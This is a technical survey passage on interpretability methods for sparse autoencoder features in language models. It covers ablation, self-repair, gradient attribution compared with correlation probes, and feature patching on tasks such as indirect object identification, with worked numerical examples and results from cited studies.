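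If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 when active, its overall mean is 0.05, so mean and zero ablation are almost the same. If it is active on 90% of tokens instead, the mean is 4.5 and zero is an unusual value. The result of mean ablation also depends on the texts used to compute the mean. If every prompt in a set activates a feature at about 3, replacing its activation with the average over those prompts changes almost nothing, even if the model depends on the feature.

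Even a modest-looking replacement value can be extreme relative to the signal a component carries. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures interventions on a scale where 1 is a component's normal value on a prompt, −1 is its value on a contrasting prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on a contrasting false one. The midpoint is 3, so an activation of zero is at −3 on this scale. Zeroing the neuron removes the distinction between true and false, but it also moves the neuron three times as far past the midpoint as the false statement does.

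Researchers must also decide how much of the feature's direction to remove. Cunningham and colleagues lowered the model's activation along that direction only until the feature stopped being active. If the model's activation has a component of 5 along the direction and the feature's offset is −2, the feature's activation is 3. Their method subtracts 3 and leaves 2, which may come from other features with overlapping directions. Because their encoder and decoder directions were identical and had length one, this equals subtracting z·d, the feature's activation times its decoder direction. When the two directions differ, the feature may still be active after subtracting z·d.

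An ablation can cover one token or all of them. In the one-layer transformer, both give the same prediction at the ablated token, because the MLP layer comes after the only attention layer and an edit at one token can't affect the others. In deeper models, later attention layers can copy information from any earlier token, so ablating a feature only at the last token may leave the same information available at earlier ones. Bricken and colleagues ablated features across the whole text, and Guo and colleagues define zero-ablation as covering every position after the first.

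### The Arabic and apostrophe features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature and marked which predictions in sample texts got better or worse. In one short text where the feature was active on every token, ablating it made every token in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. Texts where the feature was about half as active showed the same pattern, with smaller effects.

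The effect on the full stop fits the feature's label. Arabic text shares this punctuation mark with other scripts, so a feature that makes Arabic letters more likely should make the full stop relatively less likely.

The DNA feature is active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before the first DNA letter. Ablating the feature made the predictions of the following letters worse, so its early activation was helping the model predict DNA. The activations alone had left open whether this was an error in a feature that only detects DNA letters.

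Bricken and colleagues published ablations for all the features in this SAE as annotated texts. These show the direction of an effect on particular tokens more clearly than its average size, and they don't compare the effect with that of removing something else of the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test in Pythia-70M, where the edited activation can pass through later layers. Ablating their apostrophe feature lowered the logit for "s" more than any other, as expected if the model uses the feature to predict possessives and contractions such as "let's". In total, about 12,000 logits fell, roughly a quarter of the vocabulary, though the published chart leaves out changes smaller than 0.1.

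### Single-token features in six models

Researchers had chosen these few features by hand. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested a much larger group of simple features. They searched 3.9 million features from six models for single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN", and ablated only this small subset. Their breakdown by type of word covers 26,594 features.

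They selected features whose decoder directions aligned much more closely with one token's embedding than with any other's. They subtracted each feature from the residual stream where it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they ablated other features from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of the selected feature's.

In 178 of the study's 208 conditions, ablating single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the comparison features. Each condition is one layer of one model with one family of SAEs. Cho and colleagues also reported how often the token's rank among all tokens stayed within twice its original value. By this measure, a token that fell from 40th to 75th place would count as having recovered.

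| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Tokens that recovered their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

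The paper's headline recovery rate of 96% to 98% applies only to LlamaScope SAEs on two models with 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is not part of the 208 conditions. Cho and colleagues ablated 220 features in one of its 12 layers, and the drop in the logits was highly significant. Only 26.8% of the tokens recovered their rank, the lowest rate in the study. This is stronger evidence that the features matter than the LlamaScope results are, but it may not apply to the other 11 layers. In a separate test based on activations, 91% of GPT-2 small's single-token features were in the first layer.

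The word "recovery" is also misleading, because Cho and colleagues measured the rank at the layer where they ablated the feature, before any later layer could compensate. They did this by applying the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream. A high recovery rate means that the edited stream still pointed towards the token about as strongly as before, either because other features represented the token or because the ablation removed little of the token's representation. The comparison features, which had almost no effect on the token, had recovery rates of at least 99.96%.

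The model's output can also change when the recovery rate is high. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest recovery rate, but its median drop in the final logit was 0.37, by far the largest of the seven combinations in the table. The other six had medians between 0.002 and 0.027. A drop of 0.002 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%, so many of the significant results reflect very small effects.

Some features had much larger effects than these medians. Ablating number and digit features lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary noun features, which made up about half of the features. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Ablations in late layers had larger effects on the output, while ablations in early layers disturbed the token's representation more in the layers that followed.

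The choice of logit makes these results hard to interpret. The feature for "Manhattan" is mainly active when the model has just read "Manhattan", and Cho and colleagues measured the logit for "Manhattan" as the next token. Since the word rarely comes twice in a row, lowering this logit seldom makes the prediction worse. In GPT-2 small and the Gemma-2 models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a decoder direction that resembles a token's embedding also tends to raise that token's logit, whether or not the model uses the feature.

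Cho and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing the single-token features with the other features closest to the same embeddings. The single-token features had significantly larger effects in eight of nine layers. But few other features were nearly as close, so the match was poor, especially in Llama-3.1-8B.

The measured effect of ablating a token's feature also depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with another. Since the model was the same in both cases, an ablation result describes a feature of a particular SAE and doesn't measure how much the model depends on the word.

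### Features that share the work

If several features carry the same information, ablating one of them may have little effect. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew was connected with it. They concluded that ablation understates a feature's role and used steering instead.

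Suppose two features each add 4 to the correct token's logit, which would otherwise be 0, and the exponentials of all the other logits sum to 10. With both features, the token's probability is e⁸/(e⁸ + 10), or 0.997. Ablating either feature alone lowers the probability by 0.15, to 0.85, but ablating both lowers it by 0.91, to 0.09. The logit falls by 4 for each feature ablated.

How an SAE is trained affects how many features contribute to a given output. Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of the same width on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. When 25 features could be active at once, ablating a single-token feature lowered its token's logit by 0.152 on average. When 100 could be active, the average drop was 0.036. This is consistent with each feature contributing a smaller share of the logit, although SAEs with a different activation function showed no such trend.

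Duplicate information can also be present at other tokens. When Danilov and colleagues removed a behaviour at one position, the model could recover it from information at another. Ablating the feature at every token only partly solves this problem, because a different feature may encode the information at the other position.

### Self-repair in later layers

Even when no other feature carries the same information, later layers may partly offset a feature's removal, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful. They also found late MLP layers that lower the logit of the model's leading candidate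 for the next token.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for individual attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later layers. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3.

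Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a logit weight of 0.8 for the target token. Its direct contribution to the token's logit is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so ablating the feature should lower the logit by 2.4. If later layers compensate by adding back 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.9.

| Run | Target logit | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2.0 | e²·⁰/(e²·⁰ + 10) = 0.42 |
| Ablation without compensation | −0.4 | e⁻⁰·⁴/(e⁻⁰·⁴ + 10) = 0.06 |
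| Ablation with compensation | 1.1 | e¹·¹/(e¹·¹ + 10) = 0.23 |

A researcher who saw only the fall from 0.42 to 0.23 would underestimate the feature's direct effect by about half.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is too irregular to correct for with a fixed percentage. In Pythia-410M, the amount varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a head that had contributed to the right answer improved the prediction.

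Some self-repair comes from the final layer normalisation, without any other component changing its output. Removing a head's output usually reduces the spread of the residual stream, and dividing by this smaller spread makes what remains slightly larger. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the division amplifies the stream by 2%, the logit gains 0.3, which offsets most of the loss of a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for about 30% of self-repair.

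The replacement value also affects this process. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Zero ablation reduced the spread on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and resample ablation on 91%.

Ahmad and colleagues offered a different explanation in October 2026. Earlier work had left open whether later components switch on when they detect a loss or simply respond in proportion to what they receive. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an upstream signal in steps and found that the contribution of most of the later components they examined changed roughly along a straight line:

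contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal on a scale from 1 to −1, "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is at the midpoint, and γ measures how the component responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component works against the signal in ordinary runs, and ablation removes that opposition. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed this pattern, and all seven had negative γ. Of 81 later components in four larger models, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had negative γ.

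In the worked example, the compensation of 1.5 could come from a later component that always subtracts 1.5 when the feature is active and stops when the feature is removed. The feature would then add 2.4 directly and cause 1.5 to be subtracted, for a net contribution of 0.9 in every ordinary run. Ablation would measure this net contribution correctly but understate the direct contribution. If a backup instead became active only after the ablation, the feature would have been contributing the full 2.4 beforehand.

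These self-repair experiments removed attention layers or heads, or altered the signal in neurons and heads, but none ablated SAE features. Later layers also respond to the edited residual stream after a feature ablation, so self-repair is likely in that case too, but its usual size for features in small models is unknown.

### Interpreting null and positive results

If removing a feature doesn't change the output, this supports only the conclusion that the output didn't depend on that feature's contribution on the texts tested, with the rest of the model intact. It doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information the feature represents. The result is even weaker evidence if the feature was inactive on those texts, since there was nothing to remove.

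Researchers can strengthen a null result by ablating the feature at every token and by ablating related features too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task. It removes the main circuit, then tests the remaining components, and finds that some that seemed weak in the intact model now matter. If ablating a group of related features has no effect, the model probably doesn't rely on what that group represents, at least on the texts tested.

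A positive result shows that removing the feature affected the rest of the model. It doesn't by itself show that the effect is specific to that feature, matches the feature's label, or stays the same across contexts.

A feature can have a large ablation effect without being meaningful. In some models, a few very large activations dominate the residual stream, and an SAE needs features to reconstruct them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that selecting features for their large ablation effects often picks out these features, and that many of them do not reappear when the SAE is trained from a different random starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues found instead that stable features mattered more to GPT-2's predictions, so the problem may depend on the model and on how researchers measure importance.

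## Why correlation scores mispredict interventions

Ablating every feature separately is slow, so researchers usually start with features whose activations vary with the behaviour they want to explain, such as giving the right answer. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues showed that this kind of evidence does not, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They used FDFI, a method that scores features by how much their activations help predict the output, to select 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common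 the problem is.

### Attribution

Guo and colleagues argue that a score for choosing features should estimate the effect of the planned intervention. They use attribution, which they define as

attribution = average over prompts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

As before, x is the activation, Δ(x) is the edit and F(x) is the output. The gradient ∇F(x) gives, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the output changes as that number increases. Its dot product with the edit, ∇F(x) · Δ(x), estimates the change in the output, and the estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of the activation.

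In the colour example, the logit equals the second number of the activation, so the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. Ablating red changes the activation by (−1.5, 0), so its attribution is 0. Steering along green changes the activation by (−0.5, 0.87), so its attribution is 0.87. Both attributions match the changes in the logit.

The gradient g doesn't depend on which feature a researcher plans to edit. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g at every token of a prompt. Computing each feature's attribution then takes only a dot product of g with that feature's decoder direction d.

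| Intervention | Attribution at one token |
|---|---|
| Ablation | −z (d · g) |
| Patching | (z′ − z)(d · g) |
| Steering | s (d · g) |

If a feature has an activation of 3 and d · g is 0.2, the estimated effect of ablating it is −0.6. The estimate for an edit at several tokens is the sum of the estimates for each token.

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) introduced a shortcut for patching that needs only one forward pass on each of two prompts and one backward pass, however many components a researcher tests. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses that researchers would then check with real interventions.

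### Why ordinary prompts are not enough

Suppose two numbers in an activation are equal on every ordinary prompt, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), and the output is the second number. A linear regression probe that predicts the output from the first number fits perfectly, with a slope of 1. Adding 1 to only the first number doesn't change the output, although the slope implies that the output would rise by 1.

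More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two numbers are always equal on these prompts. The outputs would be identical whether the model used the first number, the average of the two, or ten times the first minus nine times the second. But adding 1 to the first number alone would raise the output by 1, 0.5 or 10, respectively. Ordinary prompts show how the model responds only along directions in which activations vary across those prompts.

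Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the average edit is not a combination of differences between the activations that occur on ordinary prompts, then any effect, positive or negative, is compatible with the same activations and outputs. No correlation, rank test or probe coefficient can determine the effect, because they are all calculated from those activations and outputs. The proof assumes the model could be any of a broad class of functions. A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

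In Guo and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, a median of 99.94% of the length of the steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This figure overstates the problem because they compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, and no evaluation group had more than 11 prompts. Eleven activations can differ along at most 10 directions, while GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at every token. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, although a probe could still be wrong for other reasons.

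### Three sources of error

A probe's prediction for an intervention is its slope times the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

They give a small example of each. The last column below adds the actual average effect of the edit.

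| Nonzero term | Activations and output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1, output is x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers, output is the second | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2, output is x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. For example, the line through the points on x³ at x = −1 and x = 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. The probe measures how the output differs between prompts, while attribution measures how it responds to a small change on each prompt.

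The omitted-variable term arises when the probe attributes the effects of correlated features to one of them. This is likely when an SAE has several features for parts of the same topic. The term also arises when an intervention changes tokens that the probe doesn't use.

The covariance term matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. In the last example, the average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so their product is −0.5. But the edit is 0 at x = 0 and −2 at x = 2, where the gradient is 1, so the average of the products is −1. Guo and colleagues found that this term was larger than the product of the averages for 24 of the 46 feature-task pairs they studied in GPT-2. Multiplying a feature's average activation by the average gradient would therefore miss much of its attribution.

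In this last example, the probe gives the actual effect and attribution is off by a factor of two. When the two predictions differ, we need to compare them with real interventions to tell which one is right.

### Results in GPT-2 and three larger models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with an SAE on the residual stream before its seventh layer, along with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their 11 tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. They measured changes in the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for each task, and used separate prompts to select and evaluate features.

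| Measure | GPT-2 small | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 2.8% to 4.6% |
| Effect of small steering steps divided by attribution (median) | 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.001 |
| Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% to 97% |
| Ablations whose sign the probe predicted | 21% | 17% to 35% |
| Average error of the gradient's ablation predictions | 0.026 | 0.009 to 0.097 |
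| Average error of the probe's ablation predictions | 0.329 | 0.196 to 0.329 |

The first row covers features that FDFI selected, with an edit that adds one unit of the decoder direction at the last token. In GPT-2, the probe's prediction for such a feature was typically about 22 times the attribution, which corresponds to a median ratio of attribution to prediction of 4.6%. Noise in the probe's coefficients does not fully explain this gap. When a simulation set the true coefficient equal to the attribution and added only noise, the median ratio for GPT-2 was about 23%.

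The gradients' agreement with small steering steps is expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the agreement mainly confirms that they were small enough and that the gradients were correct.

Larger steering steps test the approximation better. Guo and colleagues added up to five times a feature's maximum activation and counted the approximation as failing when the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. It failed for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected features, depending on the model, at one times the maximum, and for 65% to 74% at five times. The attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was in at least 95% of cases, but it was not a reliable estimate at that strength.

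Ablation is the most useful comparison because its edits have a natural size. In GPT-2, the gradient's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the measured effects within each task, compared with 0.24 for the probe's. In the two Gemma models, the gradient's correlation was 0.57 to 0.60, so it usually predicted the direction of an effect but was less reliable about its size.

### How much of the gap comes from the design

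The probe predicted the correct sign in 21% of cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It scored this low because it used only the last token of the prompt, while the ablations covered every token except the first. If a feature was inactive at the last token, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign. In 15 of the 41 GPT-2 combinations with non-negligible attribution, the feature was never active at the last token of the evaluated prompts.

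After seeing these results, the researchers tried probes that averaged over all tokens in a prompt. One used the dot product of the activation with the feature's decoder direction, and another used the SAE feature's own activation.

| GPT-2 small, zero ablation | Last token only | Average decoder score | Average SAE activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations where the probe ignored the edit | 39% | 0% | 0% |
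| Opposite sign to the attribution | 41% | 40% | 34% |
| Attribution as a share of the probe's prediction | 42% | 29% | 17% |

Averaging solved the problem of missing tokens, but the probes still disagreed with the attribution. Across all four models, the averaged probes had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, and the attribution was typically 6% to 30% of the value they predicted. The signs were compared with the attribution rather than with measured ablations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 21%. They do suggest that a fairer probe would get the sign right in GPT-2 much more often than 21% of the time, though not reliably.

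The evidence that probes overestimate effects is stronger than the evidence that they get the sign wrong. In the steering test, the probe and the intervention used the same token, so missing tokens can't explain the overestimate. Signs also often disagreed in that test, but noise alone would have produced at least as much disagreement. The attribution and the coefficient had opposite signs in five of the 20 GPT-2 combinations where both were clearly different from zero.

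A probe's sign can also depend on which other variables are in the regression. When Guo and colleagues added the feature's scores at other tokens and some general components of the activation, the coefficient for the last token changed sign in 6 of 29 GPT-2 cases. The attribution did not change because the intervention was the same.

### Choosing features by attribution

Correlations also ranked features poorly, which may matter even to researchers who use them only for ranking and don't need the predicted sizes to be right. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of a model and a task, checking how often each score picked the feature with the largest steering effect per unit from those FDFI had already selected. With steering at the maximum activation, attribution succeeded in 16 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1, while random choice would succeed in about 3. At five times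 the maximum, attribution succeeded in only 5.

They then used each score to choose up to 10 features per task and ablated them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 cases. In GPT-2, the average effect was 0.467 standard deviations for attribution and 0.013 for probe coefficients. Attribution's sets also had larger effects than FDFI's in 23 cases, but the average lead was not statistically clear, and FDFI's sets had larger effects on average in Gemma-2-2B.

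Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, had reported a similar advantage in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ablated 10 features for each reading-comprehension question that the model had answered correctly. The model still gave the exact answer 92% of the time when they chose the most active features, but only 51% of the time when they chose features by activation times gradient. Both studies judged the features by the size of their effect, which is what attribution estimates, so they don't show that attribution finds features with clearer meanings or more useful effects.

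Probes may fail partly because they ignore how active a feature is. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

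Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. However, when Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features without the gradient, using both alignment with the probe and activations, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers. Evidence from ordinary prompts can therefore help find influential features, but it can't establish what an intervention will do.

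Research on steering also suggests that correlation scores may be a poor guide to which features to intervene on. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best selection method. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* finds that features with strong effects on the output work better for steering than those that mainly detect something in the input.

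### Where the gradient estimate fails

Attribution takes little compute because it assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27) between estimated and measured effects for connections between model components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make the method miss important components.

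A gradient-based estimate of an edit's effect can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and one scores 10 higher and so gets 99.995% of the attention. The gradient is then almost zero. If an edit lowers that token's score by 20, the estimated loss is about 0.1 percentage points of attention, but the token actually loses nearly all its attention. The other failure occurs when positive and negative contributions cancel in the gradient.

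*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to curvature in the layers after the edit. The median error was 5% for attention heads and 42% for the whole residual stream at one token in GPT-2 small, and 4% and 45% in Pythia-410M. These results fit Nanda's earlier observation that attribution patching works better for small parts of a model's activations than for large ones.

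A single SAE feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so attribution estimates of its effect should be among the more accurate ones. Zhang and Wang found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 between attribution estimates and actual patching effects on the IOI task, using about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The lower correlations for ablation in the Gemma models suggest that this accuracy doesn't extend to every model and intervention.

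Researchers can correct the estimates without measuring every effect. Zhang and Wang added a term for curvature, which reduced the average error for these SAE features by 81% to 86%. But the correction needs an extra backward pass for each feature, so they recommend using it only where an estimate looks unreliable. Researchers tracing circuits also use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the original and edited activations. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that errors on the same prompt often have the same sign, so measuring a small sample of components exactly can help correct the rest. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower with this method than when using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

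Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly accurate attribution would not show that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In the earlier example of two features that each add 4 to the correct token's logit, ablating both lowers the token's probability by 0.91. Each feature supplies half of the combined increase in the logit, but its attribution, estimated from the gradient, is only 0.013 because the probability is already close to 1 and small changes in the logit barely affect it.

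A high attribution means that a small change to the feature would affect the output if everything else stayed fixed. The feature may not be necessary, because the model might still produce the same answer through other features if this one were missing. It may not be sufficient either, because its effect may depend on other features active on the same prompt.

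## Swapping features between prompts and tracing circuits

Patching can test whether a particular set of features is enough to change a behaviour. Attribution can't show this, though it can suggest which features matter. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and copies features from one run into the other until the output changes to match. If a few features are enough, the SAE represents the difference between the prompts compactly.

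### From Bob to Vanessa

Cunningham and colleagues did this for the IOI task in Pythia-410M in 2023. They paired each base prompt with a counterfactual version that changed one name, for example by replacing Bob with Vanessa in the prompt where Alice gives Bob a snack.

They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt first and saved its predictions and the feature activations at every token. Then they ran the base prompt up to the same layer and replaced the residual stream x at each token with

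x + (z₁′ − z₁)d₁ + (z₂′ − z₂)d₂ + … + (zₖ′ − zₖ)dₖ

The sum covers only the k features selected for patching, and z′ is a feature's activation on the counterfactual prompt. Suppose a "Bob" feature has an activation of 4 on the base prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, while a "Vanessa" feature has activations of 0 and 5. Patching both subtracts 4 times the Bob direction and adds 5 times the Vanessa direction. Patching only the Bob feature removes Bob without adding another name.

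The score was the KL divergence between the patched run's predictions and those on the counterfactual prompt, so lower is better. These made-up probabilities show how it behaves:

| Run | "Bob" | "Vanessa" | All other tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.08 |
| Base prompt with some features patched | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |

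Cunningham and colleagues decided which features to patch first by adapting ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically. This produced a greedy ordering, averaged over 50 examples, in which patching the next feature usually lowered the divergence further. A greedy ordering may miss the smallest set of features that works, because two features that help only in combination can both rank low.

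They ranked principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, in the same way, along with the features of a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty. In layer 11, SAE features reached a given KL divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes to the residual stream than principal components did. The non-sparse dictionary did not have this advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

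Patching every feature still left some divergence, because any part of the difference between Bob and Vanessa that the SAE failed to capture stays as it was in the base prompt. If e is the SAE's reconstruction error on the base prompt and e′ is its error on the counterfactual prompt, then with all the features patched the model receives the counterfactual activation minus (e′ − e). SAEs trained with a larger sparsity penalty reconstruct less accurately, and their curves levelled off at a higher divergence.

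The experiment is good evidence that a small set of SAE features can carry a difference that the model uses. It measured the number and size of the edits, but not whether a person would label the features that changed the output as names.

### Features built from known variables

Principal components are a weak baseline. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared SAE features with features they built from the variables that matter for the task. They used IOI in GPT-2 small, where Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

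Three variables describe each prompt: the indirect object (the name to predict), the subject (the repeated name) and which of the two comes first. For each value of each variable, Makelov and colleagues averaged a head's activations over all prompts with that value, then subtracted the overall average to get a feature for that value. If the overall average is (3, 2) and the average with Mary as indirect object is (5, 2), the Mary feature is (2, 0). If the Anna feature is (0, 3), they could change Mary to Anna in the activation (6, 3) by computing (6, 3) − (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (4, 6).

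They scored each edit by checking whether it led to the same prediction as replacing the whole activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt. Swapping one built feature for another matched the full replacement more than 80% of the time for every variable and group of heads they tested, which showed that a few directions could control the task. They then trained two groups of SAEs on the same heads, one on IOI prompts and the other on general web text, and looked for the SAE features whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the counterfactual one.

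| Features | Number changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the known variables | 1 removed and 1 added | Over 80% agreement with full replacement |
| SAEs trained on IOI prompts | 2, 4 or 6 | Changed the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object |
| SAEs trained on web text | Often 32 or more | Needed this many for a statistically significant effect |

Edits to the subject were mostly uninformative, because the predictions with no edit were already nearly the same as those with the full replacement. For the web-text SAEs, the edits often removed almost everything the SAE had reconstructed, which comes close to replacing the whole activation.

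As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on IOI prompts with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. These SAEs did much worse than the ordinary IOI-trained ones, so learning the directions had helped. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, which is the most damaging result in the paper because researchers normally train SAEs on general text.

These results may not generalise far, because the researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and the web-text SAEs often preserved the model's predictions poorly. The researchers also chose features by how close the edited activation came to its target, rather than by their effect on the output as Cunningham and colleagues had, so a smaller set with the same effect might exist. The two studies also used different models and different parts of the network. Their results are compatible, since SAE features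 can be better than principal components and still fall well short of features built using knowledge of the answer.

The SAEs did better on tests of their feature labels than on tests of editing. Makelov and colleagues looked for features that were active on nearly all the prompts with some property, such as a particular indirect object, and on few others. Both the IOI-trained and the web-text SAEs had many such features. In the IOI-trained SAEs, keeping only the features with clear labels preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed much of it. Using the labels to choose which features to edit also worked nearly as well as choosing freely. The labels were therefore informative about what the features did in those SAEs, though with web-text SAEs an edit still needed many labelled features.

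Edits may have required so many features because SAEs can miss variables with weaker signals and split others across many features. One name mover head represents both names in its queries, the vectors that determine what it attends to, and removing either name from them changes the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.5. The SAEs learned features for individual indirect objects but for few subjects, apparently because the subject's signal was slightly weaker. When Makelov and colleagues artificially weakened the indirect object's signal, more subject features appeared. A variable can therefore influence the output without having its own SAE feature. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features without clear meanings. Patching any one of them would change the represented order on only a fraction of prompts.

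### A feature that predicts failure

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked instead for features that are active when GPT-2 small gets IOI wrong. The model failed on 61 of their 300 prompts. Of the 24,576 features in an SAE on the layer 8 residual stream, the one most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" in a public database. It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes.

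The explanation was the word "keys". In 45 of the prompts, one person gives the other "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of these, compared with only 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on the prompts about keys and almost inactive on the rest.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used ablation rather than patching to test whether the feature causes wrong answers by bringing in the wrong sense of "keys". When they subtracted the feature from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts, the number of right answers fell from three to two. Accuracy on the other prompts did not change.

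This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that removing this one feature would correct the answers. Other features were almost as strongly associated with failure and may have the same effect, or the error may arise before layer 8. The choice of feature also depended on which prompts were sampled. In each of five random samples, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys, but this feature ranked first in only one. A classifier that predicted failure from the raw residual stream did as well as one that used the top 100 SAE features.

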